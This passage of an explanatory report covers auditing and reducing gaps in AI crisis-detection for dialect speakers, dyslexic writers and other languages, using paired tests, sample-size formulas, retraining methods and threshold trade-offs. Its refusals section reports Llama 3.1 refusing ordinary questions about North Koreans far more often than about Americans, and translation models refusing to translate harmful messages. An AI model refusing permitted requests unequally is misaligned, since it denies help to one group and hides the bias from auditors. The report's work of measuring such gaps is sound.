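The system misses four times as many at-risk messages in the dialect, but it also raises 30 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy is the same in both forms. Accuracy can hide such differences even when a test has equal numbers of at-risk and harmless messages. If a system misses 10% of at-risk messages and flags 15% of harmless ones in one form, and misses 15% and flags 10% in the other, it is 87.5% accurate in both.

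Demographic parity is another common measure that can mislead. It compares groups by the share of people flagged. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, where they predicted from hospital records which patients would attempt suicide within 90 days of a visit. Equal shares are a poor goal for crisis detection because one group may be at higher risk, and a fair detector should then flag more of its members.

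Their second measure, which they call the equalized odds ratio, divides one group's detection rate by another's and leaves out false alarms. They cite a rule of thumb that a ratio of at least 0.8 is acceptable. A detector that catches 95% of at-risk messages in one group and 76% in another would pass, with a ratio of exactly 0.8. Comparing miss rates shows the size of the problem much more clearly, because the detector misses 24% of at-risk messages in the second group, almost five times the 5% it misses in the first.

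### A worked paired test

Suppose an auditor runs a paired test on 500 at-risk messages, each in standard English and in a dialect, and the classifier gives these results:

| | Caught in dialect | Missed in dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in standard English | 410 | 40 | 450 |
| Missed in standard English | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The miss rate is 10% in standard English and 15% in the dialect, so the detection gap is 5 percentage points. The 410 messages caught in both forms and the 35 missed in both say nothing about which form does better. Only the other 55 do. If dialect made no difference, about half of these 55 would be caught only in standard English and half only in dialect. McNemar's test measures how far the real split, 40 to 15, departs from this:

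(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625/55 ≈ 11.4

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 11.4 or more would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The size of the gap is less certain, and could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 points.

The auditor should repeat the test with harmless messages to measure how false-alarm rates differ between groups. A chatbot may reply differently each time, so the auditor should send each message several times. These repeats are not independent evidence, so the auditor should combine them into a single result per message before applying McNemar's test. Messages by the same writer also tend to resemble one another, so 500 messages from 20 people are weaker evidence than one message from each of 500 people.

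Pairs are more realistic when they start from the nonstandard version. For example, a dyslexic adult could write the original and someone else could correct only the spelling. This keeps the phonetic spellings and wrong words that random typos leave out. For a dialect, a fluent speaker should confirm that both versions mean the same thing and sound natural. A third version with random typos can help separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling, as in the audit of image filters by Kim and colleagues.

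A paired test measures only the effect of how a message is written. Both versions have the same content, so the test can't show whether people in a group also express distress through different topics, such as pain or money. Goel and colleagues instead added a sentence about the writer's identity, without changing how the message was written.

### How many messages an audit needs

When each group writes its own messages, there are no pairs, and the audit needs more of them. To tell apart two miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of at-risk messages needed from each group is approximately

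*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real one at 80%. For miss rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680.

Finding 680 at-risk messages among ordinary conversations requires reading a great many conversations. The last column below assumes that 0.15% of conversations are at risk. This is OpenAI's figure for weekly users, so it is only a rough estimate for conversations.

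| Miss rates to tell apart | At-risk messages per group | Random conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 130,000 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | about 455,000 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 | about 2.6 million |

If a group writes 5% of a service's conversations, an auditor needs about 9 million conversations to get 455,000 from that group. An audit of a mental health chatbot would need far fewer, 68,000 per group at the 1% rate that Stamatis and colleagues found on Ash. A paired test needs even less data. If results for the two forms differed as often as in the example above, about 340 at-risk messages, each in two forms, would give the same 80% chance of finding the gap.

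False alarms are easier to study because harmless messages are plentiful. Distinguishing a 5% false-alarm rate from a 7% rate takes about 2,200 harmless messages per group, and almost any random sample of that size is suitable.

The crises a system misses are all among the messages it doesn't flag, so reading only flagged messages doesn't solve the shortage. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of a million messages, and clinicians find that 3,000 of these are real crises. They then read 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged messages and find 2 more. Scaled up, that is about 995 missed crises, or a miss rate of 25%. But with only 2 found, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 55%.

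Even large datasets can contain too few cases from one group. Josselyn and colleagues had records of 755,322 visits, of which 1,141 came before a suicide attempt. For two of the study's four prediction tasks, the test set contained 112,545 primary care visits, including 3,698 by Black patients, only one of whom had attempted suicide.

A model tested on one case can only have a miss rate of 0% or 100%. The specialist mental health test set included only 12 Black patients who had attempted suicide. If a model missed 6 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. Josselyn and colleagues describe the models' results as unfair to Black patients, but acknowledge how small the numbers are. There are too few cases to establish or rule out a racial gap in these tasks.

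Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide…*, analyzed 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people at seven US health systems. For suicide attempts, their models ranked patients by risk about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though the estimates for some groups were imprecise. For suicide deaths, three groups, including Black patients, had too few cases to calculate a margin of error. The rate among Black patients was about 8 deaths per 400,000 specialist visits.

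A detector can rank messages well within each group and still miss more at-risk messages in one group than in another. If it scores every message in a dialect slightly lower, their order can still be right, but more of the at-risk ones will fall below a shared threshold. Both studies used health records, so their results don't show how well software interprets different kinds of writing. A shortage of cases like theirs would affect an audit of messages in the same way.

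The more groups an auditor tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show a gap by chance. If an auditor compares ten groups with the standard form at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) when the tests are independent. A surprising gap in one group therefore needs a second test on new messages.

### Refusals as missing data

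A chatbot's refusal may contain little text to score, and auditors often discard it. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can conceal unequal treatment. The researchers asked three small open models about people with various mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. In one set of questions, about situations such as renting the person a room, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

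Discarding the refusals hid the fact that Llama refused one group more often. Including them did not help, because the scoring tools measured biased language and a polite refusal contains none. The tools that could distinguish biased from unbiased replies mostly scored refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to face less bias. One word list seemed to detect the difference, but only because it contained "can", which matched the "can" in "I can't".

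Mistakes in counting refusals can change an audit's result. In a second set of questions, the team's software at first missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because "can't" had a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Correcting this raised the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76.

The same problem could easily arise with referrals. Suppose 200 people write at-risk messages in standard English and another 200 in a dialect. The chatbot refuses 10 of the first group and 60 of the second without offering help, and gives a referral to 90% of the rest in each group. An audit that drops refusals would show a 90% referral rate for both groups. With refusals counted, 171 of the 200 standard English writers (86%) got a referral, compared with 126 of the 200 dialect writers (63%).

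Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group beside the content scores, with a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. A crisis audit needs a few more categories, because a refusal that includes a crisis line is better than an empty reply. It should also count incoherent replies as failures. Azime and colleagues found that models often avoided helping with harmful requests in African languages only because their replies were garbled or incomplete, and a test for harmful content alone would have passed these replies.

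### Grouping messages without guessing who wrote them

To compare groups, an auditor has to know which group each message comes from, but services rarely know whether a user is dyslexic or what their first language is. Using software to guess from the writing would create a record of people's likely disability or race, which could harm them if it leaked or if the company used it for something else. The guesses would also often be wrong, since neither spelling nor dialect reliably shows who the writer is.

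A paired test avoids the problem because it compares two versions of the same message and needs no information about users. For real conversations, an auditor can group messages by what is visible in the text, such as the share of misspelled words, the number of AAE features or whether the message mixes languages. The results should then describe "messages with many AAE features", not "Black users". The software can count errors for each kind of message without storing a label on anyone's account.

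Sorting mistakes make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a detector's miss rate is 10 points higher for AAE than for standard English. If 60% of the messages sorted as AAE are really in AAE, and so are 10% of those sorted as standard English, the measured gap will be about (0.60 − 0.10) × 10, or 5 points. Fluent readers should therefore check a sample from each group. This is especially important for AAE because the dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues checked was often wrong.

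Some questions require knowing who the writer is. Dyslexic people who rely on a spellchecker may send messages that are spelled correctly but contain the wrong words, and a count of misspellings would put these messages in the standard group. Auditors can instead recruit volunteers to share a diagnosis or first language for the study alone, with a clear understanding of what they are sharing and why. These volunteers may not be typical of their group.

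### What companies have to report

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of crisis detection do not break results down by how users write. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes a wave of new US state chatbot laws. Legislators proposed about 100 bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. New York's 2025 law requires operators of companion chatbots to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

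Most of the state proposals share provisions, including procedures for detecting crises and referring users to help, and annual reports on safety measures and harmful incidents. JCOTS's list of these common provisions does not include results by dialect, language, literacy or disability, though an individual law could still require them. The commission also warns that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague and that no technical agency exists to clarify them or oversee audits.

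Virginia's JCOTS suggests that companies report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make, under what conditions, and when a chatbot responds badly to a crisis. These figures would be useful, but the total number of referrals can't reveal a detection gap. Referrals could be low because the detector misses more messages in a dialect or because fewer people are in crisis. To tell the difference, regulators would also need companies to report, for each kind of writing, the number of at-risk and harmless messages tested, both error rates with their margins of error, and the number of refusals.

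## Retraining and other ways to close the gaps

Once an audit has found a gap, developers can retrain the classifier, repair the text before classifying it, or change what the service does with a score. Most of the evidence comes from proxy tasks. The most direct evidence comes from the Lebanese helpline, where further training on real calls greatly reduced the share of at-risk callers that the models missed. Nobody appears to have tested any of these options on crisis messages from people known to be dyslexic, to speak a dialect of English or to write in a second language.

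### Whose mistakes count during training

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. A common choice is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.11, and 30% gives about 1.20. Ordinary training minimises the average over all *N* training messages:

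average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N) / *N*

A group that supplies few messages hardly affects this average. Group-balanced sampling keeps the same loss but draws equal numbers of messages from every group for each adjustment. If *L* is the average loss within a group and there are *G* groups, training then minimises

balanced loss = (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*_G) / *G*

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a method from a 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Following the formula in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), it solves

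min over θ of [ max over *q* of (*q*₁*L*₁ + *q*₂*L*₂ + … + *q*_G*L*_G) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and the weights *q* add up to 1. The total is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so that group determines what the classifier learns next.

Suppose 99.5% of training messages are in standard English and 0.5% are in a dialect, and compare two invented classifiers:

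| | Standard English loss | Dialect loss | Ordinary average | Balanced average | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.106 | 0.650 | 1.20 |
| Classifier B | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.111 | 0.205 | 0.30 |

A is far worse than B for dialect speakers but very slightly better for everyone else. Ordinary training selects A because of that slight advantage, and the other two methods select B.

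GroupDRO can work poorly when one group is hard for reasons that training cannot fix. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) points out that focusing only on the worst group causes problems when groups differ in noise or in the size of their losses. Crisis labels are noisy even in ordinary English. If annotators often misread a dialect, GroupDRO could end up mostly fitting their mistakes.

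Simply balancing the training data between groups may be enough. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared more complex methods with discarding examples from large groups or giving small groups more weight. Balancing did about as well for the worst-off group, and training was faster. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between finished models than for training them, so a developer with only a few hundred dialect messages has good reason to save many of them for testing.

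### Retraining an image filter on dialect

Kim and colleagues tried all three methods on new classifiers with the same design as NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter that had flagged many harmless prompts in AAE and Chicano English. They divided their prompts into 12 groups, one harmful and one harmless for each of the six varieties of English. They kept a tenth of the original prompts for testing, along with every dialect version of those prompts, so that no classifier was trained on another version of a test prompt.

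The team varied the share of standard English in the training data but kept the total size the same. It trained each classifier 10 times with different random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The table shows averages over the 10 runs. The false-alarm gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between a dialect's false-alarm rate and that of standard English.

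| Standard English in training data | Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | False-alarm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.7% | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 98.7% | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| One-sixth (equal shares) | Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 |

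The difference between the first and last rows is large enough to be convincing. A classifier trained only on standard English can develop a serious problem with dialect, and training it on equal amounts of each variety removes the problem without changing the classifier's design.

The comparison between methods is much less certain. At 99.5% standard English, balanced sampling accounts for 6.2 of the 6.9 points that GroupDRO gains in the worst group, so Kim and colleagues credit balanced exposure to the dialects rather than GroupDRO's focus on the worst group. But some runs collapsed, and worst-group accuracy typically varied by 17 to 20 points between seeds. With only 10 runs, even the 6.2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

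Surprisingly, ordinary training nearly closed the gap even when only about 40 of the roughly 4,150 training prompts (1%) were in a dialect. But one language model wrote all the dialect prompts, which probably made them more regular than real speech. The harmless prompts came from photo captions, so they may have been easy to tell from harmful ones in any variety of English. Telling a suicidal message from a bitter joke is harder, and 40 examples are unlikely to be enough.

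Kim and colleagues consider fully balanced data impractical for many dialects and recommend balanced sampling instead. But when 99.5% of the data was standard English, each dialect group had only about two prompts. Balanced sampling would repeat each one roughly 170 times in one pass through the data, so a classifier could memorise the prompts without learning much about the dialect.

The retrained classifiers also detected harmful prompts about equally well in every variety, whichever method the team used. The experiment therefore shows how to close a gap in false alarms but provides no evidence about closing a gap in misses, which is more dangerous in crisis detection.

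### Training a model to give both versions the same score

A broader approach is to train a model further on writing that was underrepresented in its original data. Dorn and colleagues tested one such model, Latimer, in their study of emotion in AAE tweets. Latimer is based on GPT and was further trained on folk tales, oral histories and community publications from around the world. It wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in tweets with many AAE features as in others, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o mini. It missed joy 3.5 times as often in those tweets, compared with 4.0 times for GPT-4o mini. Latimer's overall F1 was slightly lower, at 0.56 against 0.59.

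These improvements are too small to solve the problem and may be partly due to chance. They are also weak evidence about the effect of dialect training, because the paper does not report how much of Latimer's extra text was in AAE or whether any of it was labeled for emotion.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, targeted the difference between dialects directly. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in AAE and standard English and had language models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. One of their measures is the counterfactual fairness gap:

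gap = (|*s*₁ − *a*₁| + |*s*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*s*_N − *a*_N|) / *N*

Here *s* and *a* are the scores for the standard English and AAE versions of each pair. The bars remove minus signs, so if a model scores one AAE tweet a point too high and another a point too low, the gap is 1 and not 0.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on most of the pairs, using the score it had originally given the standard English tweet as the correct answer for both versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the average difference between dialects shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section lists them among those that didn't.

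When the model saw both versions side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing models to be fair reduced bias in many cases, but the results depended on the wording. Prompts can do more in other tasks, as the clinician-written prompt tested by Goel and colleagues did for crisis resources.

Trait ratings are a distant proxy for crisis detection, and the method would need a change before anyone used it there. If the classifier already misses a message in standard English, copying that score to the dialect version makes the two equal and leaves both people without help. Developers could instead use clinicians' labels and add a penalty for unequal scores:

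total loss = loss for the correct label + λ × |score for standard form − score for other form|

λ sets how much equality counts in the total. If it is too high, the easiest way to reduce the total is to give every message nearly the same score, which would make the classifier useless for everyone.

### Making misspelled and dialect examples

Balanced training needs examples, which developers often have to create. Sperduti and Moreo describe two ways to use artificial misspellings. Developers can add misspelled copies to the training data from the start, or they can take a model trained on clean text and train it further on misspelled text. Researchers developed many of these techniques for machine translation.

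It is uncertain whether training on artificial errors prepares a model for real ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that in earlier studies, such training helped only with the same kind of error and made results on clean text worse. But its own method, which mixed several kinds of random letter errors, made translation from German, French and Czech more reliable on text with natural errors.

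Training a classifier on text with random typos might help dyslexic writers somewhat, because the classifier could learn to rely more on the rest of the sentence when a word is misspelled. But it would not learn which misspellings go with which words, since random typos rarely produce phonetic spellings such as "becos" or wrong words such as "witch" for "which".

*Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) instead took errors from a list of common English misspellings compiled by the publisher of the Oxford Dictionaries. These are mistakes that people really make, but they are the mistakes of writers in general.

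A closer imitation of dyslexic writing would start with text by dyslexic adults. Developers could count how often the writers misspelled each sound or word in a particular way, then write a program that adds errors to clean messages at the same rates. The errors should include wrong words and misplaced spaces. The program should also imitate individual writers, since some people misspell a word the same way every time and others vary. The final test would still need real messages from people whose errors the program had not copied.

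Developers can use rule-based software or a language model to convert training messages into a dialect, but either can exaggerate the dialect's features. Fluent speakers should correct a sample before training begins, because a classifier trained on exaggerated African American English may work well on similar text but poorly on real messages.

Developers also need to add these examples to both the at-risk and the harmless messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a classifier that screens requests to chatbots, says that its developers at first translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged harmless sentences, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", with near certainty. Similarly, a crisis detector trained on data with misspellings only in the at-risk messages might flag a dyslexic person's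 shopping list.

The opposite mistake causes misses. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline chatbot replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but the classifier's detection rate dropped by 17 percentage points. They then switched to pairs of similarly worded replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe.

A crisis detector would benefit from two kinds of paired examples. The first pairs a message with its dialect version, which should get the same score because it means the same thing. The second pairs a figure of speech such as "This job is killing me" with a real statement of suicidal intent, and these should get different scores even if they share words.

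### Safety classifiers for many languages

HaloGuard 1.0's developers built a set of 1.26 million prompts and used a language model to translate part of it from English into 46 other languages. They instructed the model to preserve slang and tone, but to write Hindi in Devanagari, "never Romanized Hinglish". Each translated prompt was in a single language. The translations therefore leave out much of how Hindi speakers write online, and the developers acknowledge that the classifier only partly covers text that mixes languages.

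HaloGuard 2.0 screens the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages. Its multilingual version was trained on more than a million conversations in 17 languages, then on extra examples that targeted its errors. On 29,053 test replies, misses fell from 1,531 to 360 and false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482. The table shows false-alarm and miss rates in four of the languages for the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 and for HaloGuard 2.0.

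| Language | HaloGuard 1.0, requests: false alarms / misses | HaloGuard 2.0, replies: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 0.3% | 4.7% / 4.6% |
| Arabic | 22.9% / 2.0% | 6.2% / 7.4% |
| Hindi | 68.5% / 5.8% | 12.8% / 22.2% |
| Thai | 62.7% / 8.7% | 10.0% / 12.0% |

HaloGuard 1.0 handled Arabic requests almost as well as English ones but flagged about two-thirds of the harmless requests in Hindi and Thai. The report attributes this to a shortage of harmful training examples in the language groups that include Hindi and Thai. Its figures do not support this explanation, because harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the training data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where false alarms were about as common as in English. Both classifiers did worst in Hindi and Thai, so flaws in those versions of the test may be part of the reason.

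The drop in HaloGuard 2.0's misses would probably be smaller on new text, because Lenin and colleagues designed the extra training examples to address its failures on this test. The training data did not contain the test replies themselves.

The extra training also had a side effect. In an earlier round with the English version, a model trained further on the corrective examples did worse overall than the original. The team solved this by averaging the parameters of the two models:

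θ(released) = ½ θ(original) + ½ θ(corrected)

The average of the two models kept much of the correction and did better overall than either one alone. A developer who retrains a crisis detector on a narrow set of dialect messages could try the same averaging if the detector then does worse on other messages.

Better multilingual results for either HaloGuard model do not mean that more people in crisis will be found, because neither model is a crisis detector. HaloGuard 1.0 classifies encouragement of self-harm as unsafe but a request for support as safe, so a message from someone who is suicidal and wants help should pass unflagged. That is right for deciding whether a chatbot may answer, but it does not identify who needs a referral. HaloGuard 2.0 could stop a dangerous reply to someone in crisis, but it does not score the person's own message.

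Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid collecting training examples in every language. They used XLM-R, an open language model trained on text in 100 languages, to calculate an average vector for each language from translations of the same sentences. They then used these vectors to group the languages into eight clusters. Finally, they trained a safety classifier on 13 widely used languages, with at least one from each cluster, and expected it to work in the other 87.

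It did so quite well, with the larger version averaging an F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 less widely used languages that it had not trained on. In a separate test, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly higher than the 85.6 for a model trained on Sindhi.

The non-English tests were machine-translated, like most of the training data, so they may be easier than text written by native speakers. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of examples reflecting local norms, the larger version scored only 56.8. Both versions scored above 92 on harmful requests that mixed languages. That is encouraging about misses, but it is little evidence of how often they would wrongly flag ordinary mixed-language messages. The tests include some material on self-harm, but Bansal and Mishra report no separate results for messages from people in distress.

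### Correcting or translating the message first

A service can correct a message's spelling before scoring it and leave its classifier unchanged. This may help when the classifier is small and the errors are simple. An ordinary spellchecker would miss wrong words that are correctly spelled, which make up 25% to 40% of English spelling errors according to estimates cited in *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024).

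Automatic correction can also replace a misspelling with the wrong word, which is harder to notice than the original error. *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) gives the example of two Persian words that look and sound alike, one meaning "life" and the other "yard". If a corrector chose "yard" in a message about being tired of life, the corrected message would no longer express despair.

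The service can reduce this danger by scoring both versions and using the higher score:

final score = max(score of original, score of corrected version)

Suppose a classifier misses 30 of 100 misspelled at-risk messages. Spelling correction lets it catch 20 of these but makes it miss 5 that it would otherwise have caught. If the service scores only the corrected text, it misses 15 messages. If it scores both versions, it misses only 10, because it still catches those 5 in their original form. Scoring both also produces more false alarms, since either version can trigger one. Bloom and colleagues reported results with and without correction in their phone-entry study but did not test scoring both versions together.

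Spelling correction is unsuitable for dialect because it can erase distinctions in African American English grammar and add mistakes to a message that had none.

Translation into English can help when a classifier was trained on far more English than any other language, and it seems to have helped with the Lebanese helpline calls. But it can fail in ways that a spelling corrector usually does not. The developers of HaloGuard 1.0 found that translation models tended to turn short or slangy messages into polished, formal sentences, so a desperate message could sound calmer in English. Word-for-word translation can also hide the meaning of an idiom.

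A translation model may also refuse to translate a message. Refusal rates for harmful requests were typically 5% to 20% in each language, and one Swahili refusal got past a filter that looked for English phrases. If the model refused to translate a message about suicide, the crisis detector might score the refusal instead of the message and miss the risk. The developers caught refusals by comparing each translation's vector with those of 16 standard refusal phrases, which worked across languages.

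Automatic translation checks are also unreliable. In a small Amharic trial, a language model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. A service that translates messages should keep and score the originals too, and should treat a message as unchecked, not harmless, if its translation fails.

### What a lower threshold costs

The quickest change is to lower the threshold. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, and 200 of them come from different people at risk. A lower threshold cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10% but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%.

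| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk people found | 160 | 180 | +20 |
| At-risk people missed | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| False alarms | 998 | 2,994 | +1,996 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 13.8% | 5.7% | −8.1 points |

The service finds 20 more people but raises 1,996 more false alarms, or about 100 for each additional person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm leads to. The team at Cerebral was willing to review 20 false alarms to avoid one miss, so by that standard the change would take too much staff time.

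It may still be worthwhile if the only result is a gentle question such as "That sounds really hard. Are you safe right now?" Someone who was joking can quickly say so, and someone who was hinting at suicide gets a chance to talk about it that they might not otherwise have had.

A service would need much stronger evidence, reviewed by a trained person, before calling the police or a parent. At the lower threshold, about 94% of these calls would concern people who were not at risk. Officers could arrive at the home of someone who had quoted a song, and a parent could learn something that a teenager had good reason to keep private. In some families, the parent is part of the danger. People who know that a message can trigger such a call may also stop telling the chatbot how they feel, and then no threshold would detect their risk.

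If a detector raises more false alarms for messages in AAE, calling the police in response to its alerts would disproportionately send officers to Black users who are not in danger. A false alarm that led only to a check-in question would annoy and perhaps insult the user, but it would be much less dangerous.

A service can use several thresholds. It could ask a question at a low score, show a banner with a crisis line at a higher one, and request human review at a very high one. Adding thresholds doesn't by itself make detection equal across groups. If a lower threshold reduces the miss rate from 10% to 4% for standard English and from 30% to 20% for a dialect, detection improves for both groups, but the dialect's miss rate goes from three times that of standard English to five times.

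### Asking what the person means

A clarifying question also produces new evidence. Suppose the service asks all 3,174 people flagged at the lower threshold whether they are thinking about suicide. If 70% of the 180 at-risk people say yes, and 2% of the others give an answer that sounds like yes, 186 people remain, of whom 126 are at risk. This raises the share of real cases from 5.7% to 68%.

In this invented example, relying on the answer would also miss the other 54 at-risk people, who said no, gave an unclear answer or stopped replying. The chatbot should therefore keep showing the banner and watching for signs of risk after a "no", especially if the person keeps hinting at suicide.

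Questions are particularly useful for nonstandard writing because the person can explain what a spellchecker or translator would have to guess. The question should be short, plainly worded, in the user's language and answerable in one word. It should ask about the person's safety, not their spelling, because someone who has been mocked for their writing may leave if the chatbot first responds to their distress by asking whether they meant another word.

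Even gentle questions can burden a group whose ordinary messages often trigger false alarms, because its members will have to answer more of them. People who have to tell a chatbot every day that they are safe may learn to dismiss it. No published study appears to have compared clarifying questions with immediate referrals for dyslexic, dialect-speaking or second-language users. Until one does, a cautious design would show a crisis line beside the question, so that help does not depend on the answer.

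### Different thresholds for different groups

If one threshold produces unequal miss rates, a service could set a separate threshold for each group. This works perfectly in the simplest case, where a dialect lowers the logit of every message by the same amount, whether or not the writer is at risk. If that amount is 0.9, a threshold of 0.50 for standard English and 0.29 for the dialect would give both groups the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate.

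Lowering the threshold works less well if the classifier fails to recognise the dialect's words for despair. At-risk messages then get lower scores while the scores of harmless ones don't change, so a lower threshold finds more people in danger but also flags more harmless messages from other speakers of the dialect. The group still gets worse service, with false alarms replacing some of the missed crises. Only a classifier that interprets the dialect more accurately can reduce both errors.

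A service must also choose a threshold before it knows who is writing. Lenin and colleagues used a single rule for all their English tests because, in real use, there is no way to know which kind of data a request comes from. Choosing the best thresholds for each test separately would have raised their average score by about three points, but a real service couldn't do this.

Guessing a user's dialect or disability would raise the same privacy problems as an audit, but for every message. It would also fail many of the people it was meant to help. If software recognised only 60% of a dialect's messages, the other 40% would still face the higher threshold. A message that mixes languages may not belong to any one group. A rule that treats people differently by their presumed race could also be unlawful in some places.

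The case for separate thresholds is stronger for languages than for dialects. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier that gave harmless messages far higher scores in Portuguese than in French, so a shared threshold made little sense. Software can usually identify a language more reliably than a dialect, and many users choose a language in their settings. The service would still need enough at-risk messages in each language to set the threshold properly.

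Users who find writing hard could also turn on a setting that makes the chatbot quicker to ask a check-in question and keeps its replies short. The setting would not need to record a diagnosis. Many people who would benefit might never find it, so it could not replace a better classifier.

Retraining avoids most of these difficulties. Developers need to know each writer's group only for the training and test messages, and the finished classifier can apply the same threshold to everyone.
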